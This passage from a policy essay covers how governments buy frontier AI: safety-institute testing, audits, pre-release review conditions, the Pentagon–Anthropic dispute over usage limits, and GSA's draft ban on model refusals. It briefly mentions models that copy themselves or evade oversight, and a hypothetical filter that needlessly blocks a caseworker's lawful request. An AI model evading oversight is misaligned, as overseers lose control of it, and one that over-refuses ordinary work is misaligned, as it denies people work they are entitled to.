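Two government bodies already have some of that expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST in the US, and the AI Security Institute belongs to DSIT in Britain. Both test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on national security testing. That week, Whitford (2026) reported in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* that the Trump administration was expanding voluntary assessments while using federal contracts to influence developers.

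Such tests are in some ways better evidence than a system card, because the testers don't depend on the developer for fees and may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that no private evaluator is allowed to know. But the developer takes part voluntarily, and an agreement to test a model doesn't show how the model performed. The British institute said in 2024 that its evaluations were not meant to designate any system as safe. A supplier that writes "tested by the AI Security Institute" in a bid may have passed, failed or received a list of problems it has yet to fix.

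A buyer should therefore ask which version the institute tested, when it was tested, whether the safeguards were on, what the institute found and what the developer changed afterwards. If the findings are confidential, the developer may be unable to answer. The institutes could help by publishing a short notice for each model that lists the version, the test date and the types of risk tested, even if they kept the results secret. A city could then at least confirm that a test took place.

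An institute has limited staff and chooses which models to test. If the city gives points only for a test by that institute, it favours the developers the institute picked, much as the province in the coffee judgment favoured coffee with a particular label. The city should describe the evidence it wants, for example an independent test of this model for help with cyberattacks, and accept it from any competent body.

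### Audits required by law

Buyers may soon get better evidence from audits that developers have to undergo anyway. According to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026), Illinois has passed S.B. 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier AI models. A buyer anywhere could ask a developer for the audit report, or a summary, at almost no extra cost to either. By contrast, the outside assessments planned for US defence suppliers were expensive partly because each company would have had to buy one just to keep its contracts.

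The city won't learn much about a particular model from an annual audit, because a developer that releases a new model every two months will release six between audits. An auditor who spends weeks in the company can learn more about how it guards its weights, whether it keeps proper incident records and whether anyone can stop a release in practice. This is awkward for European buyers, who have the least freedom to score these company-wide matters.

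The value of an audit also depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, a developer with an undemanding framework will pass easily. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for these frameworks and never lower them. It also calls for independent assurance that developers meet the standards. If Congress passed such a law, a public buyer could ask for proof of compliance instead of judging each framework itself.

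### A safety review before any federal contract

Three months earlier, the same organisation had proposed using contracts more directly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had just made the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks more pressing. In a letter to President Trump dated 11 May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) welcomed reports that his administration planned to screen frontier models before release, and recommended "conditioning federal contracts on having completed the established pre-deployment evaluation" and on "receiving a greenlight for release". Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026) described this as withholding contracts from developers that fail, but the letter's wording would also exclude developers that never took part.

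The condition would apply to large developers rather than to particular models. A developer would be covered if it had spent at least $100 million on computing power for training frontier models in the past 12 months or earned at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. Related companies would count together, so a developer couldn't avoid the condition by splitting itself up. The letter argues that a threshold based on a model's characteristics would soon be out of date, because today's systems also draw their abilities from scaffolding and computing power. A small firm that made an unusually dangerous model would escape review, which seems a real gap, although the letter presents the exemption of "small tech" as an advantage.

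Reviewers would start with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They might later add risks such as models that copy themselves, evade human oversight or carry out AI research on their own. CAISI would develop the tests and at least advise on the reviews, perhaps with help from the national laboratories. The letter also proposes incident reports for both released and unreleased models, and a public catalogue of methods and findings that omits trade secrets and dangerous details.

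A pass-or-fail condition would put more pressure on a developer than a scored requirement. In the earlier invented example, a scored safety requirement on a contract with $100 million of profit was worth $18 million to Anthropic. Suppose instead that Anthropic can't win at all without the review and has a 50% chance with it. If it is again 90% sure that the Pentagon will apply the rule, the review is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $45 million. That would make up for a delay that cost Anthropic up to about 1.7% of one month's revenue. Anthropic would probably accept a short review, but might give up the contract if the review delayed an important model by months.

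Many agencies buy through resellers, and the letter leaves open whether a reseller would lose its contract if the developer lacked a green light. It also doesn't define how large an update must be to need a new review. If every update needed one, CAISI could run short of testers, as the defence cybersecurity programme ran short of assessors. If none did, a developer could get approval for a cautious version and change it the following week.

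The White House took a softer approach in June with Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to establish a framework for the secure deployment of frontier models. Mintz describes the pre-release part as voluntary. A developer can therefore decline a review without automatically losing its federal business, though an agency could still ask about reviews in its own tenders.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had also anticipated that the government might abuse the power to approve models. It recommended that reviewers from a government body step aside while that body was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's blacklisting when the letter arrived. Recusal would protect a developer from reviewers whose own agency had a grievance against it, but it would do less if the pressure came from the White House, which is in charge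 of both the reviewers and the agencies that buy the models.

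## What happens when the government wants fewer safeguards?

A government can also use its contracts to make a developer remove restrictions. The Pentagon tried this with Anthropic, which gave up most of its limits on military use but kept two. The government then went far beyond looking for another supplier, and two federal courts have disagreed about whether its actions were legal.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

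US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed even offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

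That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop all the restrictions except those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, a model could combine millions of records, each lawful to collect, into a profile of every person in a city. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its values.

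Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, says that at a meeting in December, Anthropic offered to let the Pentagon call in real time and ask for an exception to the limits. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy, but an officer in the middle of an operation would understandably not want to call a software company for permission.

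On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract to buy AI services, so from then on Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general rule.

### From a deadline to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The court later pointed out that these threats conflict, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

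Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a company that made boots for the army from using Claude even to answer emails from civilian customers.

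The formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes and were narrower than the posts. They excluded Anthropic from Pentagon systems and from other companies' work on those systems. The government's only justification in the California case was a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

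Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. The California court blocked one of them, along with the wider bans, on 26 March. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges tell the military how to buy AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

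### Why the courts reached different results

The statutes use similar words, but the differences mattered:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might cause harm** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
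| **Court** | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| **Decision** | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld, 2 to 1, on 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 is about covert acts such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in negotiations. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

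The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might switch off Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to the models once the military was running them, the government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin found nothing to support this fear. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new model, and the Pentagon decides when to start using it.

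The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. It gave Congress no account of the less intrusive measures it had considered. Its own rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while still negotiating with the company. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban private companies from all business with Anthropic.

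Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to a National Law Review commentary for contractors, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. The word doesn't always imply a bad motive (a pilot manipulates the controls of a plane). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They could therefore accept Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive and still rule against it.

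Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it and so covers only deceptive or subversive acts. By the same logic, a library rule against "stealing, defacing or otherwise handling" books presumably doesn't forbid reading them. The majority can answer that the list also includes extracting data, which a supplier may do for innocent reasons such as billing.

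Henderson warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces contract restrictions it dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. Her concern is justified, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, which counts as manipulating the product on the majority's reading. According to National Law Review, the ruling could even reach a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay. The Pentagon must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the majority accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over a slower review of each system that used Claude.

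The courts disagreed about more than the wording of the statutes. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that the private negotiations had stayed polite, while Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The D.C. Circuit considered much the same events and found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had worked with the company through years of public advocacy and excluded it only when it refused the contract term. Part of the difference may be that Lin was also ruling on the social media posts and the ban on private business, where the evidence of retaliation was probably stronger.

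Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about prior notice. Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before designating it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit excused the lack of notice on grounds of urgency, pointing to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

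### What is still in force

The designation under section 4713 still applies, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it "as part of the performance of" their contracts. It is unclear whether that phrase covers, for example, personnel software built on Claude that a contractor's whole staff uses, including the people who work on a military contract. National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. If many do, they will partly recreate the boycott that Lin struck down.

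The ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude. GSA expanded its discounted agreement with Anthropic a month later, so a benefits agency can now buy Anthropic's models even though a defence contractor may have to remove them.

The Pentagon had in the meantime reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent, the conflict with the California ruling and the importance of the issues. In California, Lin granted a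 permanent injunction. A second National Law Review commentary, published after the Washington ruling, reported no further action in the California case.

### GSA's ban on refusals

Three days after the designations, GSA published the first draft of its AI clause, which would have made similar demands of companies selling AI to civilian agencies. Contractors would have had to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and the systems could not have refused requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies".

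It is hard to say exactly what this would have required. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, add a separate filter, or forbid a use only in its contract. Under GSA's draft, contractors did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A contractor would therefore probably have had to turn off a filter and give up a contractual ban, but could have left a trained refusal in place. However, trained refusals usually follow from a developer's policies too, and the draft did not explain when a policy counts as discretionary.

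Agencies have good reasons to dislike some refusals. Suppose a caseworker asks the benefits assistant to summarise a doctor's letter about a claimant's suicide attempt, and a filter blocks the request because it mentions self-harm. The block makes nobody safer, and the claimant may wait longer for a decision.

But the draft applied the same rule to much more dangerous requests. A government laboratory may have a lawful reason to ask how to make a nerve agent. A benefits office almost certainly doesn't, so a filter on such questions wouldn't hinder its work and could block a hacker who used a clerk's account to ask. The draft let an agency and its contractor change these terms for a particular order, including by agreeing to keep the filter. But the contractor couldn't have kept it without the agency's consent, and few benefits offices would have thought to raise the matter.

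The same draft already contained the seven-day notice of weakened safeguards. GSA apparently wanted to know when a developer loosened safeguards, while reserving the right to override some itself.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and three other advocacy groups filed objections. EFF argued that "lawful" is a weak limit because the government interprets surveillance law loosely and finds loopholes in it. EFF's argument is close to Anthropic's about surveillance, but it concerns ordinary agencies that hold tax, health and benefit records. EFF also said companies would have to disable their guardrails whenever these might block a government request. That was a fair reading for filters, but it overlooked the exception for retraining.

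GSA narrowed the licence in June. Accounts of the final clause mostly cover data, notices and testing, and it is unclear whether any of the ban on refusals survived. Because the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, a developer that wants to keep a restriction would be wise to negotiate it into the contract rather than rely on a usage policy on its website.

### Who should decide?

The government's main argument is that when a supplier forbids a lawful use of its product, it overrules the people who were elected to make that decision. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a military programme, but neither can replace the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

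If the Pentagon bought models from four developers and each had its own list of forbidden missions, officers would have to remember which model they could use for what. A developer might also lengthen its list later. The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. The legal site Lawfare, which considered the bans unlawful, agreed that Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability.

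Even rare refusals can disrupt a long task. If a model refuses 0.5% of lawful requests and refusals are independent, an operation that needs 100 such requests has about a 39% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

The same arithmetic supports Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons. A weapon that picks the wrong target in 0.5% of attacks has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attacks. A model that never refuses an order can still be unreliable, and its developer may know more about its mistakes than a general does. Manufacturers routinely limit how customers may use their equipment, for example by setting the maximum weight a helicopter may carry.

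This comparison is less convincing for surveillance, where Anthropic objected more to the law than to Claude's performance. Congress arguably should change the law if it is out of date, but until Congress acts or a court rules, officials decide for themselves what is lawful, and people can't easily challenge surveillance they don't know about.

The best reply to the government is that it could have bought from someone else. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that a customer who doesn't trust a model can stop buying it. Switching would have left military decisions to the government without making a company supply a product for uses it considered unsafe. The Pentagon answered that Claude could still have reached its systems through subcontractors. Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that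 ordinary purchasing rules appear to have ways to deal with it.

A buyer can also guard against unexpected restrictions without requiring the developer to allow every lawful use. Before awarding the contract, it can ask for the list of prohibited uses, test the model on a few hundred lawful requests from its own work, and count the refusals. The contract could then bar the developer from adding restrictions during the term without the buyer's consent, or let the buyer stay on the version it tested. If the buyer needs a use that the developer won't allow, it will find out before it depends on the product.

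### What rivals accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth said he had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time of the ban. Under Hegseth's January memo, that contract and any other new AI services contract should contain the "any lawful use" term. The California order does not give the wording of any rival's contract, so it doesn't show whether officials made exceptions.

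OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost its place, so his judgment is weak evidence. A contract can permit every lawful use while software around the model still blocks some requests. The arrangement for Claude Gov was nearly the reverse, since Anthropic's contract prohibited the two uses but its monitoring could not block them. Whether OpenAI's arrangement restrains the military more or less than Anthropic's depends on what the safety layer can block, who controls its settings and whether the Pentagon can turn it off.

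Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### The price of keeping a restriction

Before 2026, a developer that refused a contract term could reasonably expect to lose only that contract. Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon agreement, which was a tiny share of its revenue, but it told the California court that the government's full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. The D.C. Circuit observed that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. Lin's injunction had blocked the broadest measures since March, however, so the rise doesn't show that they were harmless.

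A smaller developer might not survive a designation. For example, a company with $200 million in annual revenue might earn 60% of it from defence contractors. If it were designated for refusing a single contract term and lost half of that business, it would lose $60 million a year, or 30% of its revenue.

A vendor is in a stronger position when it has something the government wants. In April, while the government was defending the ban in court, White House officials were discussing ways to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. A developer with an ordinary model could not expect the same treatment.

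The two rulings also have different implications for developers. If Lin is right that Anthropic's public criticism provoked the punishment, a company might keep its restrictions by negotiating quietly, but that won't help if the D.C. Circuit is right that the refusal itself was the cause. The D.C. ruling may also make developers warier of training refusals into a model, since the majority treated that training as manipulation. They could write their limits into the contract instead, but if a developer can't see how the military uses its model, it can't know whether the military respects those limits.

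Trade associations told the California court that other contractors among their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. That fear gives developers a reason to say less about what their models won't do, which every public buyer needs to ask about.

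## Can procurement replace AI safety law?

Public buyers can use contracts to get better products and more information, but contracts can't replace a law on how developers test and release their models. Much of the AI that governments use never goes through a tender, and a contract does little for people who haven't signed it. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over contract terms partly because no AI statute settled what the military could do with Claude, and some advocates see contracts as a quick way to fill such gaps.

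### The case for using contracts

A government can add a safety requirement to its contracts without waiting for legislators to pass an AI law. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari make this argument for US states in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). Legislation can be slow. In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, but he withdrew it in 2026 and plans to try again next session, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In the meantime, a Utah agency buying a benefits assistant could have asked the vendor to do both.

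State AI contracts could be much better. Kim and Kesari analysed contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These shares are a rough measure of the contracts' quality, since one good clause can be more useful than ten vague ones. But some of the contracts last a decade or more, so an agency that forgets to ask for the right to test a product may go without it for years.

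Buyers might also influence developers that no law binds. In *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2021), Leila Doty and Lauren Sarkesian argued that stricter federal purchasing could lead the largest technology companies to adopt better practices, because many of them sell to the government. According to Axios, the Pentagon's contract terms can similarly become de facto rules outside the military.

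US federal spending on AI has surely grown since 2022, but probably not as fast as AI companies' revenue. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, puts federal contracts for services that rely on AI at over $2 billion in fiscal year 2022. By July 2026, Anthropic alone was taking in that much in less than two weeks.

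None of these advocates proposed doing without regulation. Doty and Sarkesian wanted purchasing rules alongside independent audits and stricter enforcement of existing law. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues wanted agencies to use an "AI Responsibility Questionnaire" while planning a purchase, evaluate vendors before the award and monitor them afterwards. Their proposal built on a March 2024 White House memo, which the Trump administration has since revoked. Officials can add or remove such requirements without a vote in Congress.

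### Who writes the rules, and who enforces them?

Sanchez-Graells, the critic of the UK's disclosure questions, thinks governments expect too much of their buyers. In March 2023 the UK government said it had no plans for new AI laws or a new AI regulator, and left public bodies to buy AI "confidently and responsibly". He replied in the University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* that most buyers can't do this. They lack digital skills and become dependent on consultants to make up for it. There are no generally accepted ways to measure qualities such as explainability. Procurement rules also limit how precisely buyers may prescribe a technical solution, so they may have to compare two quite different systems without a common measure.

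Buyers also have a conflict of interest, because they want to use the system. A benefits office with a backlog of claims has a reason not to suspend a faulty assistant. According to a commentary from the UK's Socio-Legal Studies Association (SLSA), the contract is usually enforced by the unit using the technology, not the purchasing staff who negotiated it, and that unit may accept lower accuracy. A buyer therefore has to discipline its own colleagues as well as the supplier, as Sanchez-Graells argued in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

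A buyer that can't write its own standard has to borrow one, often from the industry. A review of Sanchez-Graells's work in Jotwell, an online law journal, describes how this happens. The contract names a principle such as fairness, and the supplier decides what that means in practice, using industry standards if they exist and its own preferences if they don't. Hiring an auditor may not help, because the auditor may measure the supplier against the same industry benchmark, as Sanchez-Graells warns in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*

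He wants the UK to create an independent authority that would certify industry standards before buyers could use them, and license public bodies before they could deploy AI. The authority could concentrate scarce expertise, and it would have no backlog of claims to clear. It could also become a bottleneck. To use invented figures, if 300 councils each applied for ten licences a year and one reviewer could handle 20, the authority would need 150 reviewers for councils alone. The US defence department's shortage of cybersecurity assessors suggests that the problem is real.

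The proposed authority would also regulate how public bodies use AI, not how OpenAI tests a model before selling it to banks and schools. A country that adopted the whole proposal would still need a separate law for frontier developers. A commentary published by the Open Contracting Partnership (2024) sensibly argues that careful buying can reduce the risks that buyers control, but "cannot plug the gap left by the insufficient regulation of AI".

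### AI that arrives without a tender

The best evidence on how public bodies actually get AI comes from *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, which draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT and innovation departments. Five of the cities couldn't develop AI themselves.

The researchers conclude that cities most often acquire AI without a formal tender. Staff sign up for free services or buy subscriptions that cost too little to require a tender. Companies, foundations and universities donate tools. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". Vendors also add AI to products already in use, and several employees had trouble switching it off. One city stopped paying for Zoom over discomfort with its AI notetaker.

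"Most often" is based on what these 19 people described, not on a count of purchases. The researchers found the cities through their own contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. But smaller cities with fewer IT staff are probably no better at noticing a cheap subscription.

British councils have a similar problem. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, report on 17 interviews with policymakers, practitioners and charity staff in the summer of 2025. Participants said that council employees were secretly using ChatGPT and pasting sensitive case notes into it. One said that council traffic to ChatGPT showed significantly more than a thousand users a month. Nobody bought anything in these cases, so there was no tender in which to ask about safety.

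The strongest reason why purchasing rules can't replace a law on developers is that they apply only to AI that governments buy. If a statute required OpenAI to test ChatGPT for dangerous capabilities, the test would cover a clerk using a free account as well as a department that bought it through a year-long tender. Purchasing rules can also miss AI that governments build for themselves. Doty and Sarkesian cite a study which found that federal agencies had developed 53% of their AI in-house, though agencies may now build many such tools on purchased models.

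A city can catch more of this AI by reviewing more than tenders. One of the seven cities centrally reviewed anything involving a company, even donations. Such a review protects residents from careless purchases, but it can't make a developer test its models.

The interviews mostly support Sanchez-Graells on expertise. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how well a model fits its data, without knowing what value would be good. But a lack of expertise wasn't always the main obstacle. Some purchases went ahead although the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards, because the staff who reviewed the AI had no power to stop them. In a city where the review was compulsory, an IT director turned down a vendor that called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary". Another city's staff devised their own measures for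 a gunshot detection system after the vendor gave them none. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a reviewer with ordinary skills and the authority to refuse a purchase can achieve quite a lot.

Governments can also share expertise. In March 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed to help GSA evaluate models for the shared platform where federal agencies try out AI. But even with shared testing, an office still has a conflict of interest when it has to decide whether to switch off a tool it relies on.

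### What many different forms cost small suppliers

No one seems to have published figures on what AI questionnaires cost vendors. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people at vendors with 200 or fewer employees, but reported the vendors' worries about disclosure, not their costs.

Suppose a small firm bids for 25 contracts a year, and each buyer has its own AI questionnaire that takes 12 hours to complete. The firm spends 300 hours a year on forms, or about eight weeks of one person's time. If all the buyers used the same form, the firm could spend 12 hours completing it once and two hours adapting it to each tender, for a total of 62 hours. A large supplier has to answer the same questions but can spread those hours over many more sales.

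The GovAI Coalition designed its FactSheet to be such a common form. But most of the seven cities planned to adopt only the parts of the coalition's templates that mattered most to them. This is reasonable for a low-risk purchase and does little harm if the city drops some questions but keeps the wording of the rest. If the city rewrites the questions, suppliers have to start their answers again.

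Standardisation has its own risks. US states often use cooperative contracts, which one state negotiates and others adopt without seeking their own bids. The Federation of American Scientists warns that these contracts can lock many governments into the same terms. If the first state doesn't require vendors to give notice of model changes, the states that adopt its contract may go without that notice too.

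Technology companies make a similar complaint about state laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state requirements could be especially costly for small businesses, Keith reported. His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association has an interest in fewer rules because it represents technology companies, but the complaint is plausible. Relying on procurement instead would make the problem worse, because thousands of public buyers can each write their own requirements.

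### Contracts bind only those who sign them

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar whose ideas resemble part of the final GSA clause, is sceptical of what she calls "regulation by contract". *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) uses the example of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, which the two sides negotiated in a few days. After a public backlash that included a user boycott, OpenAI's chief executive announced changes on social media. Under one of them, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

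Tillipman points out that the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon may leave a large gap. Suppose an analyst asks the system to map a foreign company's contacts, and the answer includes detailed profiles of 50 Americans. The government could say that it never intended to monitor them. Congress would normally have debated such a word in public, and its choice could have applied to every developer. The contract's wording binds only OpenAI and the Pentagon, and another company could sign a contract without it.

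Contracts are also slow to enforce against the government. Under ordinary federal rules, a contractor that disputes an agency's actions usually has to keep working and seek money later. The 50 Americans aren't parties to the contract and probably couldn't enforce it. A statute can give people in their position a right to sue, or give a regulator the power to act for them.

Tillipman thinks purchasing does little to restrain the government but is very good at making suppliers comply. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) applies this view to the June executive order on frontier models. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, but an agency could give extra points to bidders that had taken part, and later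 reject those that hadn't. Participation would then be a condition of selling to that agency, although Congress had never voted on it.

That might be a good result if the underlying standard were sound, but outsiders can't judge whether it is. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified benchmark. Officials also told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its model assessments while agencies carry out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites. She accepts that some tests have to stay secret, but wants CAISI to publish the general method, let accredited outside assessors do some of the testing, and keep threat details in a confidential annex.

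### How law and purchasing can support each other

Accessible technology is a good precedent for combining the two. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, but didn't regulate products sold to anyone else. Tillipman explains that vendors had to document how their products met the standard, other customers began to ask for the same documents, and vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions. FedRAMP, the security programme for cloud services, began as White House guidance on purchasing and became a practical requirement for selling to agencies. Congress later wrote it into law.

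A statute can require AI developers to produce documents that buyers can use. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation on their main design choices. A city that wants software to help decide who qualifies for housing support could ask bidders for the relevant parts of that documentation instead of writing its own questionnaire. This would add little work for suppliers, and a supplier that falsified the documents would risk action by a regulator as well as the customer. Buyers could use the annual audits that Illinois will require of frontier developers in much the same way.

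A law can also make safety terms easier to negotiate. According to a commentary from the Yale Journal on Regulation, US agencies most often buy AI under Part 12 of the federal purchasing rules, which covers commercial products and limits demands that go beyond customary market practice. If no private customer gets a warning when a developer weakens a model's safeguards, an agency may struggle to insist on one. A statute requiring developers to warn all their customers would make the agency's request customary.

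A federal testing law would still leave some testing to the buyer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would not cover a small firm that builds a benefits assistant on one of those models, and no federal testing law is likely to require a test of whether the assistant gets one city's housing rules right. The city has to test that itself and put the required accuracy in the contract.

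### Can Washington override a state's purchasing rules?

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but so far its efforts have mostly left state purchasing alone. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also said the administration's proposed legislation should not override state rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI, but it put no such limit on the task force.

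The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, except in state procurement. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a new version that would preserve stricter state laws, but she hasn't released the full text. Democrats won majorities in both houses that month (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so a broad override of state laws now looks less likely.

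States would have some protection even without an explicit exception. Federal law can override a state's regulations, but courts generally don't treat a state as a regulator when it makes a purchasing choice any customer might make. In 1993 the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency require contractors on the Boston Harbor clean-up to follow a labour agreement, because a private owner could have done the same to get the work finished on time. In 1986 the court had struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. It treated the rule as regulation because Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish companies for their general conduct.

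A state agency that demands test results for the model in its benefits assistant resembles the agency in Boston. A state that refused to buy even office software from any developer without an approved safety framework would be more like Wisconsin. The European distinction between judging a product and judging a company's general policy is similar, although the American courts reached theirs for different reasons.

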